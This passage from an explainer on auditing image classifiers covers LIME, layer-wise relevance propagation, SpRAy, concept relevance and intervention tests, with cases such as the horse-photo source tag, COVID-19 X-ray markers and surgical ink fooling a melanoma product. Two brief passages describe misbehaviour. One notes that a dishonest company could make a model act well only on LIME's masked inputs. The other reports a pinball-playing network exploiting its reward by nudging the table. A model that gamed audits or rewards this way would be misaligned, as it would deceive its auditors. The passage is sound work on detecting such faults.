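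*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the husky task with 242 participants and a better design. It compared six attribution methods, but not LIME. One of the six, occlusion, is similar to LIME but covers one region of the image at a time.

The experiment measured how well participants could predict the model's answers, not whether they said they trusted it. In each of three sessions, they studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. The model was wrong about half of the images, so someone who only recognised the animals would do no better than chance.

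By the third session, people who had studied the images without explanations predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 78.1% for those who had seen occlusion maps. The figure was 84.1% for Grad-CAM and 78.0% for SmoothGrad, two methods that make relevance maps from a network's internals. The other three methods did not significantly improve people's predictions. Neither did a control map that highlighted eye-catching regions without using the model, which suggests that the useful maps did more than hold people's attention.

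This is stronger evidence than the original study provided, because people in every group saw the model's mistakes and some explanations still helped a good deal. But the bias was again deliberate and visible in the examples.

The benefit also disappeared on a harder task. Colin and colleagues asked other participants to predict when a network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped. They suggest that attributions show which parts of an image influence a model but not which features of those parts it uses. A map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network is responding to their shape, size or colour. The hospital tag should be an easier case because the network shouldn't be using the tag at all, so it matters little which of the tag's features it responds to.

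### How the patches affect the result

LIME requires the inspector to make several choices, each of which can change the explanation. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) wrote a survey, *Which LIME should I trust?*, partly because researchers had proposed so many variants to address these problems.

Whether LIME finds a fault can depend on how the image is divided into patches. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, studied a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Networks trained on the dataset they used are known to rely on identification codes on the pages as a shortcut. LIME often obscured this shortcut when the patches were standard superpixels, which group pixels by colour and position, but revealed it when the patches followed the boxes around pieces of text.

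The text boxes also made LIME more consistent. Telnoff and colleagues ran it repeatedly on the same pages and compared how it ranked the patches. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.43 for the most common superpixel method and 0.93 for text boxes. A plain grid of 16 squares scored even higher, at 0.98, although a square can easily contain a code along with much else, so consistency alone doesn't show that the patches are good.

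The engineer could draw a patch around the tag herself, but only if she already suspected it. It is generally safer to repeat the analysis with several ways of dividing the image and follow up anything that stands out in even one of them.

### Sampling and kernel width

LIME chooses its masks at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) used the Jaccard index to measure how much the explanations overlap. The index divides the number of features two explanations share by the number that appear in either. Two explanations of five features each, with two in common, have an index of 0.25.

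Researchers ran LIME 20 times on each case, with 1,000 samples per run. For a model that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements, the average similarity index for the top five features was 0.59. For a network that predicts sepsis from 600 values in a patient's record, it was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. A doctor who ran LIME twice would typically have seen two largely different lists of reasons for the same prediction.

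Drawing more samples makes LIME's explanations more stable. Zhou and colleagues' version tests whether each feature's lead over the next is statistically significant, and draws more samples if it is not. With a limit of 100,000 samples, it raised the index for the two sepsis patients to 1.0 and 0.78. They still warn that a linear model with a few features may approximate such a network poorly, even when it is stable.

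The kernel width determines how far a varied input can be from the original and still carry much weight in LIME's explanation. According to *Green LIME* (2025), a strongly non-linear model needs a small width, but an inspector who doesn't know the shape of the model can't tell how small, and researchers have not agreed on a rule.

A width that is too small can make LIME's explanations unstable. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, tested LIME on photographs with its default width of 0.25. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the top 20 patches from different runs had a Jaccard index of about 0.4, and R² was close to zero. They attribute this to the sample weights. In an image with 20 patches, a copy with half of them hidden gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so nearly all of the samples have almost no effect on the fit. The penalty on large coefficients then dominates and pulls them all towards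 zero. Tan and colleagues instead draw most of their samples close to the original and weight them equally, which gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples.

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) found default LIME much steadier. With the patches kept fixed, the rankings of the top ten agreed well from run to run, scoring 0.889 out of 1. The definition of distance may explain part of the difference. Tan and colleagues' calculation uses the number of hidden patches, while Garreau and Mardaoui describe the default as cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two lists of ones and zeros. Under their formula, a copy with half its patches hidden has a weight of about 0.5 at the same nominal width of 0.25. An auditor who reports a LIME result should therefore state both the distance and the width, and show that the result holds across several random seeds.

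### Unnatural masked images

A network may treat grey patches in a photograph as part of the picture, where a person would understand that something is missing. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave partly blacked-out photographs to a ResNet-50, the same design as the knee network. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its predictions had little to do with what remained visible.

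LIME assumes that masking part of an image changes the output because the network has lost information. If the output changes because the network responds to the pattern of masked patches, the coefficients mean very little. Jain and colleagues compared LIME explanations made with eight masking colours and found that, for the ResNet-50, they agreed hardly better than random ones. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest also changed the network's predictions no faster than removing random patches, but this result is harder to interpret because the test itself blacks out patches and so has the same defect.

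He, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with removal tests in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*. In one example, a model that looks for security flaws in code lost more confidence when they deleted 20% of the words at random than when they deleted the 20% that an explanation method marked as most important.

A vision transformer avoids the problem because it processes an image as separate pieces, so an inspector can leave pieces out instead of painting over them. Jain and colleagues got much better explanations that way. They also fixed the ResNet-50 by retraining it on images with missing patches. Neither remedy is much use to an auditor who has to explain the version already in service.

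Masking can also fail when a patch already resembles the colour that replaces it. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that such a patch may get a coefficient near zero even if it is important. By default LIME fills a patch with its own average colour, so a smooth patch of snow still looks like snow. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fill colours on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and none led LIME to rank the plaster highest. It did rank the plaster highest when they replaced hidden patches with realistic background from an image-generating model. That model was trained on photographs of places and faces, so an engineer working with X-rays would probably need a different one.

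Because LIME's masked copies are unnatural, a dishonest company can also build a model that recognises them and behaves well only on them.

### Faults that no patch can show

LIME can only attribute a prediction to the parts it has defined. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". The colour is everywhere, so the presence or absence of particular patches can't explain the prediction. Similarly, a network that reads knee X-rays could learn to predict arthritis from darker images if one hospital's scanner produced them and that hospital treated more arthritis. LIME wouldn't identify the darkness as the cause, because hiding any one patch would leave the rest of the X-ray just as dark.

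LIME also can't show that a prediction depends on something missing from the input. Suppose the knee network predicts "no arthritis" for an X-ray because the tag is missing. LIME hides parts of the image but never adds any, so none of its patches can represent the missing tag. The engineer would have to paste a tag onto the X-ray and see whether the prediction changed.

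## Relevance maps and how they exposed Clever Hans behaviour

LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs. An inspector who can also see inside a neural network can trace a prediction back through its layers to the input pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which does this to produce a relevance map that gives each pixel a score called its relevance.

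### The backward pass

When a network makes a prediction, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In most image networks, the unit then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function called a ReLU (rectified linear unit).

LRP starts from the output score and works in the opposite direction. It divides the relevance of each unit among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. If unit i has activation a_i, and its connection to unit k has weight w_ik, the basic rule gives i this share of k's relevance:

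R_i←k = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

The sum in the denominator covers all the units that feed k. A unit's own relevance is the total of the shares it gets from the layer above. Since the shares of each unit add up to what that unit had, the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of the pixels add up to the output:

Σ R_pixel = f(x)

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares this conservation property to Kirchhoff's laws, under which the current that flows into a junction of a circuit must also flow out.

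A toy version of the knee network shows the arithmetic. It has two inputs, the brightness of the hospital tag (here 2) and the narrowing of the joint (here 1), and two hidden ReLU units, A and B:

A = 2 × tag + 1 × joint = 5
B = −1 × tag + 3 × joint = 1
arthritis score = 2 × A + 1 × B = 11

A contributed 10 to the score and B contributed 1, so those are their relevances. The tag supplied four fifths of A's sum, so it gets 8 of A's 10. B's sum of 1 consists of −2 from the tag and 3 from the joint, so the tag gets −2 and the joint 3.

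| | From A | From B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Joint | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 11 |

An input's relevance can differ from the amount the score would fall without it, so an engineer who wants to know the effect of removing an input has to remove it and rerun the model. The tag has a relevance of 6, and covering it lowers the score by 6, from 11 to 5. The joint has a relevance of 5, but covering it lowers the score by only 3, from 11 to 8. Without the joint, B's sum is negative and B outputs zero, so the tag can no longer lower the score through B.

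### Choosing a rule

Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints, and warn that conservation alone does not guarantee a unique or meaningful map. In the toy network, two other rules also produce maps that add up to 11, like the first one. If each unit's relevance goes only to the inputs that raised its sum, the tag gets 8 and the joint 3. If it goes to all inputs in equal shares, they get 5.5 each, which gives no information about the prediction.

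Researchers use rules like these, often different ones for different layers. The basic rule can give absurd values when contributions nearly cancel. If the tag contributed −2.99 to B and the joint 3, the sum would be 0.01, and their shares would be −299 and 300 times B's relevance. A common remedy, the ε-rule, moves the denominator slightly away from zero. This breaks conservation, as do bias terms, the constants that most units add to their sums. Still, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found in *Analyzing Classifiers* that the ε-rule gave the best maps for one type of model, judging by how fast the prediction weakened when they disturbed the most relevant regions first. An auditor presenting a relevance map should therefore name the rule used, as she would state the kernel width for LIME.

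### Relevance and gradients

A gradient map shows how much the network's score would change with a small change in each pixel, while LRP divides the score itself among the pixels. In the toy network, the gradient is 3 for the tag and 5 for the joint, so a gradient map would rank the joint first, but LRP ranks the tag first.

But the two are closely related. A formula in the review by Samek and colleagues implies that, in a ReLU network, the basic rule multiplies each input by its gradient. Here that gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the tag and 1 × 5 = 5 for the joint. Some of the other rules work like a smoothed gradient, which is useful because gradients in deep networks are noisy. When Samek and colleagues ran consecutive video frames of a weightlifter through a network, the gradient changed much faster than the prediction.

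LRP's basic rule assigns no relevance to an input of zero, however large its gradient. If a missing tag leaves the corner of an X-ray black, LRP therefore can't show that the network relies on the tag's absence, and neither can LIME.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared the two kinds of map on a network that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. LRP highlighted the ball. The gradient was strongest in the area around the ball, where a ball would have changed the prediction most. Later in training, the network learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall. LRP relevance shifted to the tunnel, but the gradient maps never highlighted it. Several members of the team had helped to invent LRP, so the comparison is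 not neutral, but the results do fit the mathematics.

LRP requires internal access because its backward pass uses the weights and activations of every layer. An inspector who can only query the model can make a cruder map by covering one patch of the image at a time (occlusion). Samek and colleagues note that this works even on a model behind an online service, but it is slow. On a ResNet-50, the architecture of the knee network, they produced 189 maps per second with LRP and only 4 per second with occlusion. At those speeds, 10,000 X-rays would take under a minute with LRP and about 42 minutes with occlusion.

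### The horse tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. It covers 20 kinds of object, including horses, boats and aeroplanes. *Analyzing Classifiers* used LRP to compare two models on the dataset, and Lapuschkin and colleagues later examined the same models in more detail.

One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes small image patches by their edges and textures, summarises them in a long list of numbers, and applies a linear model to the list. The other was a deep neural network. Average precision measures how well a model ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't. The deep network was better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.1% against 60.0%, but the two scored almost the same on horses, with 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

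For horse pictures, the deep network's relevance map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where the researchers found a small source tag. Similar tags appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures, all from the same horse-themed website. Because the tags were in both the training and test images, using them improved the classifier's benchmark score.

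Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. After they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the deep network's prediction hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are much better evidence than the heatmap, which only showed the researchers where to look. Researchers can test medical models in the same way.

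The Fisher vector classifier was probably prone to this fault because it computes separate features for different regions of the image, so a mark that is always in the same corner is easy to learn. The deep network already had features for recognising animals because it had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection that includes zebras and several other categories related to those in PASCAL VOC.

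The Fisher vector classifier similarly relied on the water at the bottom of the picture to identify boats, and treated boats that interrupted the water as evidence against "boat". It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Its average precision on boats was still 70.9%, not far below the deep network's 77.2%.

*Analyzing Classifiers* also measured this reliance on surroundings. PASCAL VOC has boxes drawn around its objects, so the researchers could divide the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it:

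μ = mean relevance outside the box / mean relevance inside the box

A high μ means the model relies heavily on context. It would be a practical screening measure for the engineer if someone had drawn a box around the joint on every X-ray. But it doesn't show whether the context is legitimate, and it would miss a tag inside the box.

### What the maps added to subgroup tests

The horse study also offers some evidence on whether explanations find faults that subgroup tests would miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the horse pictures into groups and compared how many horses each model recognised in each group. The Fisher vector classifier did considerably better when the tag was present, so a subgroup test could have exposed the fault if anyone had thought to sort the pictures by tag.

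The same subgroup comparison would have been misleading on its own for the deep network. The network recognised more horses in pictures with show-jumping hurdles, which suggested that it too relied on the hurdles, but the relevance maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees instead. Photographers tend to catch a jumping horse from the front, and the network was particularly good at recognising horses in that pose. The maps are persuasive here, although editing out the hurdles would have tested this more directly.

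Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played Atari's Video Pinball better than people do. Its relevance maps did not highlight the flippers, the levers a player uses to hit the ball. The network nudged the virtual table to roll the ball back and forth over a scoring switch, just gently enough to avoid the game's tilt penalty. A real pinball machine would probably have ended the game after a few such shoves. The network was doing what its designers had rewarded, and they could not have told from its score that the method would fail elsewhere.

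### Sorting thousands of maps with SpRAy

Someone had to look at each of these maps, which is impractical for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore devised Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person has to look at only a few examples from each group. It works as follows:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class, such as every horse picture.
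2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 20 and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph and look for a large gap between them, which indicates how many clusters there are.
5. Divide the maps into clusters and inspect the images in each.

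The eigenvalues come from a matrix called the graph Laplacian,

L = D − W

where W has a 1 for every pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair, and D lists on its diagonal how many links each map has. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups.

Suppose there are six maps. Three highlight a horse and three highlight a tag, and each map has links to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The two zeros show that there are two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate, so add one link between a horse map and a tag map. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still indicates two clusters. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised form of L, which lets them compare classes of different sizes.)

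For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the gaps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The four clusters corresponded to these ways of recognising a horse:

- the horse and its rider
- a source tag in an upright picture
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in a wide picture

The tag accounts for two clusters because shrinking pictures of different shapes to the same square puts it in different places. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, since it takes up few pixels. The deep network's relevance maps for horse pictures formed a single cluster.

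SpRAy can also help auditors choose which classes to examine first. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, which is low when the maps fall into well-separated groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second.

### The aeroplane padding

The deep network also had a fault. Its relevance maps for aeroplanes had unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues, and one small cluster of maps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image.

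The cause was a routine step in preparing the data. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had extended each photograph by copying the pixels at its border. A picture of an aeroplane in flight usually has clear sky at the top and bottom, so the copied pixels formed smooth blue bands. The network had learned to use these bands as evidence of an aeroplane.

To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the images square in other ways. For aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Padding with random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it much less. For pictures of other things, sky-blue padding raised the aeroplane score, especially when it was above and below the picture. The padding was a secondary cue, since most of the relevance for aeroplanes was on the aeroplanes themselves. Lapuschkin and colleagues leave open whether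 the network's earlier training on ImageNet contributed to its reliance on padding.

Researchers had already inspected this network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the padding. In 2015, *Analyzing Classifiers* had concluded from such maps that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. This illustrates the danger of certifying a model because its explanations look sensible. The researchers were experts and had the right maps, but the fault showed up in only a small share of the pictures.

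SpRAy can also miss faults. It compares maps position by position, so a tag that appeared in a different place on every X-ray might never form a cluster. A fault that affects every image in the same way might not stand out either, because all the maps would fall into one large cluster. The engineer should therefore look at examples from the main cluster as well as from the unusual ones. She also needs X-rays that contain the tag, and someone has to recognise what the images in a suspicious cluster have in common.

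Lapuschkin and colleagues had full access to these research models. They trained the Fisher vector classifier with public software and fine-tuned the deep network themselves. They also had the images, knew how they had prepared them, and had no company to persuade. Nobody had planted the horse tag fault, so the case is good evidence that relevance maps can reveal something new to a model's own developers, but it is much weaker evidence about outside audits. An auditor with only query access could have pasted the tag onto a car and seen the answer change, but she could not have made the LRP maps that led the researchers to the tag.

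### Where, but not how

The horse tag was easy to recognise as a fault. A map is less informative when it highlights part of the animal itself, as in the fox experiment by Colin and colleagues.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The relevance map highlighted its head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe. Maps for other bird species also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body.

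That observation supports Rudin's criticism that maps for different classes can look alike, as in her example of the husky and the flute. She says this happens because such maps tend to highlight edges, which are in the same place whatever the class. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct class, which she calls misleading because the map could look just as sensible if the model were always wrong.

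An inspector can guard against this by also making a map for a plainly wrong answer. If the two maps match, the highlighted area does little to explain why the network preferred one answer. The horse tag finding holds up against Rudin's objection because it did not rest on a single map. The two models had different maps for the same picture, removing the tag removed the bright corner, and adding the tag changed the answer.

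A single map also does not show how certain it is. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) examined a photograph a network had labeled "castle", in which LRP gave positive relevance to a lamppost as well as the castle. They randomly switched off parts of the network many times and made a new map each time. The castle stayed relevant in nearly all the maps, but the lamppost did not. Their cautious map keeps only the pixels with positive relevance in at least 95% of the runs. An engineer searching for faults might prefer the opposite setting, which shows everything relevant in even a few runs, because a weak cue like the aeroplane padding could vanish from the cautious map.

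### Maps for single concepts

Achtibat and colleagues introduced Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which is meant to show what the network recognises in the places a relevance map highlights. An ordinary LRP map adds together the relevance that reaches the pixels through many different units, whereas CRP keeps only the relevance that passes through a chosen unit or group of units.

In the toy network, for example, the relevance that passes through A is 8 for the tag and 2 for the joint, and the relevance that passes through B is −2 for the tag and 3 for the joint. The ordinary map shows only the totals, 6 for the tag and 5 for the joint. The separate maps show that A responds mostly to the tag, while B responds to the joint and the tag reduces that response.

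In a real network, nobody knows in advance what a unit responds to, so CRP collects the images in which the unit was most relevant to a prediction and crops them to the part that mattered. Achtibat and colleagues choose images by relevance because a unit can be highly active without having much effect on the prediction. For the flicker, they found units for dots, red spots, black eyes and stripes. The dotted plumage mattered most, although the ordinary map had highlighted the head. The researchers named these units by interpreting the example images, so the method still relies on human judgement, but the images provide much more information than a bright patch on a map.

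*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that makes this kind of analysis searchable. SemanticLens collects the images that activate each neuron most strongly, crops them, and passes them to a second model, such as CLIP. This model places images and text in a common space, where a picture of a dog lies close to the word "dog". The average position of a neuron's images represents what the neuron responds to. An inspector can then type "watermark" and get a list of the neurons closest to that word. CRP shows which predictions those neurons affect.

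With LRP, the engineer would have to find a picture whose relevance map highlights the tag. SemanticLens would let her search the network directly for neurons that respond to tags or written letters. She could also list the neurons that match none of the concepts she expected, which is more useful if she doesn't know what the fault is.

Dreyer and colleagues examined the class "ox" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Among the relevant neurons that matched no expected concept, they found ones for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks, all of which often accompany oxen in the training photographs. They generated pictures that contained Indian people, palm trees or carts, but no ox. With only one of the three present, the network's ox score almost always stayed below its score for real oxen (an AUC above 0.98). With all three together, the AUC fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among the network's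 top five answers for more than half of the pictures, so testing the cues one at a time would have made the fault look harmless.

They then examined 26 more classes and found relevant neurons for spurious or background features in every one, including snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". A neuron that responded to dark-skinned people contributed to "steel drum", which an auditor concerned with discrimination would want to know. But because every class had such neurons, finding them is not much help in deciding which classes to worry about. Some use of background is normal, and a relevant neuron may have little effect on the final answer, so the auditor still has to test how much each cue changes the predictions.

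In a network for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, SemanticLens found neurons for signs that dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. It also found neurons for rulers, sticking plasters and reddened skin. The network treated plasters and red skin as strong evidence against melanoma, and rulers as slight evidence for it.

The results depend on how well the second model handles the subject. Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions for the melanoma network, and the engineer would probably need one trained on X-rays. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which makes their average position hard to interpret. This was a particular problem in vision transformers, where Dreyer and colleagues had to use an approximation because CRP was not yet available. Like LRP, CRP and SemanticLens need access to the model's internals, so an auditor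 who can only send queries cannot use them.

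## Testing a suspected spurious feature by changing the input

If a relevance map is bright over the hospital tag, the engineer has reason to suspect that the model relies on the tag. She can check by removing the tag from the image and seeing whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag on horse photos. An outside auditor with only query access can run the same test.

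### How to run an intervention test

1. State the suspected feature and the direction of its effect, such as "the tag raises the probability of arthritis".
2. Make pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, either by editing an image or by photographing the same thing twice. Remove the tag from X-rays that have it, and add it to X-rays that don't.
3. Make a control edit of the same size somewhere that should not matter.
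4. Compare how much the two edits change the prediction.
5. Repeat the test on data from another site.

The suspicion in step 1 can also come from a model's known errors, without an explanation method. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of software for detecting bleeding in the brain, reports that the most sensitive product's false alarms were often clear image artefacts or normal anatomy. An auditor could test either as a suspected spurious feature.

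The control matters because a network may respond to any disturbance of the image. The effect of the tag is

effect = average output after the control edit − average output after removing the tag

Suppose covering the tag lowers the average probability of arthritis from 0.95 to 0.60, and covering an empty corner of the same size lowers it to 0.93. Of the 0.35 drop from covering the tag, 0.02 is the network's response to a covered patch, and the remaining 0.33 is the effect of the tag.

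When a probability is near 0 or 1, a small change in it can mean a large change in the odds. If the predicted probability of arthritis falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the odds fall from 999:1 to 99:1. Researchers therefore often measure the change in the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is a drop of 2.3 in this example.

Comparing each image with an edited copy is much more informative than comparing images that happen to have the feature with images that don't. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that detects strokes in CT scans, compared scans that had artefacts with scans that didn't. The software found 64.7% of strokes in scans with artefacts and 58.7% in scans without. But only 17 of the stroke scans had artefacts, so the true rate for such scans could plausibly be anything from 38% to 86%. The two groups also contained different patients. Adding a realistic artefact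 to each clean scan would have let the researchers compare results for the same patient with and without the artefact.

Step 5 should cover different equipment as well as different hospitals. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a breast-cancer screening AI did about as well as the usual double reading on Siemens and GE machines, but considerably worse on Philips machines, even with a separate threshold for each make.

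### How much a flag and a test are worth

An invented example shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose 10% of models have a given fault. An explanation method flags 80% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones. An intervention test then detects 95% of the faults and gives a false alarm for 2% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
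| Before any inspection | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Flagged by the explanation | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| Flagged, and positive in the test | 76 | about 5 | 93% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 630 | 3% |

Each result multiplies the odds of a fault by the rate at which that result occurs in faulty models divided by the rate in sound ones. The flag multiplies the odds by 80/30, or about 2.7, and the positive test by 95/2, or 47.5. The odds start at 1 to 9 and end at about 14 to 1, mostly because of the test.

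If the auditor already knew which feature to suspect, she could catch more faults by skipping the explanation and testing all 1,000 models. She would miss 5 of the 100 faults instead of 24, but she would run 650 more tests than if she tested only the flagged models.

The calculation assumes that the two methods make their mistakes independently. LIME hides parts of the image with grey. If grey patches themselves disrupt the knee network's predictions, LIME may wrongly flag the tag, and an engineer who then covers the tag with a grey rectangle may wrongly confirm the finding. Her test would add very little evidence, so she should use a different kind of edit, such as filling the space with nearby background.

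### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated what such networks had learned. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They had complete access to the networks because they trained them themselves, following the published designs and using similar data. None of the networks they tested was a product in use.

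The researchers were already suspicious because the 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and other online images, while all 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the label. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Performance also dropped for simpler models, and for the original networks when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

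Explanations then suggested which differences mattered. Relevance maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the laterality markers, the letters that identify the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The GAN changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed markers. Because it had learned from the images rather than the classifiers, the researchers checked that its edits reliably changed the classifiers' predictions.

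In the intervention test, swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray lowered the model's predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one. The odds therefore fell to about 1/280 of their original value for the first image and rose about a millionfold for the second.

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image and calculated

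p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number that had a larger effect than the marker. The p-values were 0.000999 and 0.005, so no random patch beat the marker in the positive image and four did in the negative one.

The relevance maps also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to be at the top of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. When the researchers moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, the log odds rose by 6.57. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

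The marker figures come from a single pair of X-rays, so they show that a marker can have a very large effect but not how large the effect usually is. The control could also have been stricter, because a marker is a bright letter with sharp edges and most random patches of an X-ray are much plainer. Swapping in a different letter of the same brightness would have shown whether the marker's style mattered or any bright shape would have had the same effect.

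Testing on the Spanish X-rays could not expose every fault, because they had the same difference in positioning. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in images from either source. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a clue and remain accurate in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease, but this is a rough estimate because they did not measure how much of the remaining accuracy came from such clues.

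Some differences between sources affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast could distinguish positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. To test whether a network uses sharpness, an auditor would have to blur or sharpen entire X-rays rather than swap patches.

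### Surgical ink and a melanoma product

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tests whether the ink affects Moleanalyzer Pro, a neural network sold by the German company FotoFinder and approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers trained it on more than 120,000 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin.

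The researchers photographed 130 moles with and without ink. They also cropped the marked images to leave only the mole.

| Images | False alarms among 107 benign moles | Melanomas found, out of 23 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 | 22 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 58 | 23 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 3 | 23 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. An auditor who looked only at the AUC might have thought the effect was minor. The ink raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, so their ranking, which the AUC measures, changed much less than the number of moles above the threshold.

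The comparison between marked and unmarked moles is convincing because the patients, the moles and the network were the same. A second photograph of each unmarked mole would be a useful control to show how much the score varies between photographs. The cropped images are harder to interpret because they produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones. The unmarked images had no ink to remove, so cropping must also have helped in some other way.

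The researchers set out to study the ink, which suggests that their suspicion came from clinical experience. They also made gradient heatmaps, which linked the ink to the false alarms. The heatmaps required some access to the network's internals, but the main result required only its scores. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to associate ink with melanoma because melanomas in its training images had markings more often than other lesions did.

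### The same product in 2025

In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested Moleanalyzer Pro on 350 skin lesions, each photographed both through a dermatoscope and as an ordinary close-up. They cropped the close-ups, partly to reduce the influence of skin markings. The product detected 88.2% of the malignant lesions in the dermatoscope images but only 60.5% in the close-ups. Its developers had trained it on dermatoscope images, but many general practitioners and patients can only take close-ups.

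For 114 lesions, the product was right in only one of the two photographs, 76 times with the dermatoscope and 38 times with the close-up. The difference in totals is smaller, at 38, because it was right about 279 lesions with the dermatoscope and 241 with the close-up. The study cannot identify a single feature as the cause, because the photographs differ in magnification, lighting and the amount of surrounding skin.

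A plain accuracy check gives even less information about causes. In *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025) compared the product's scores with biopsy results for 373 lesions at two Australian clinics. The product detected 63.2% of the melanomas and correctly cleared about 54% of the other lesions. Its AUC was about 0.61, not far above chance. Studies of the same product in Europe and America had reported melanoma detection rates of 81.6% to 97.1%.

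These results don't show what went wrong. Every lesion in the Australian study had looked suspicious enough to a doctor to need a biopsy, so the cases may have been harder. Differences in skin, sun damage or photography could also have contributed. An auditor could test the effect of photography by photographing the same lesions with different equipment.

### Edits that change too much

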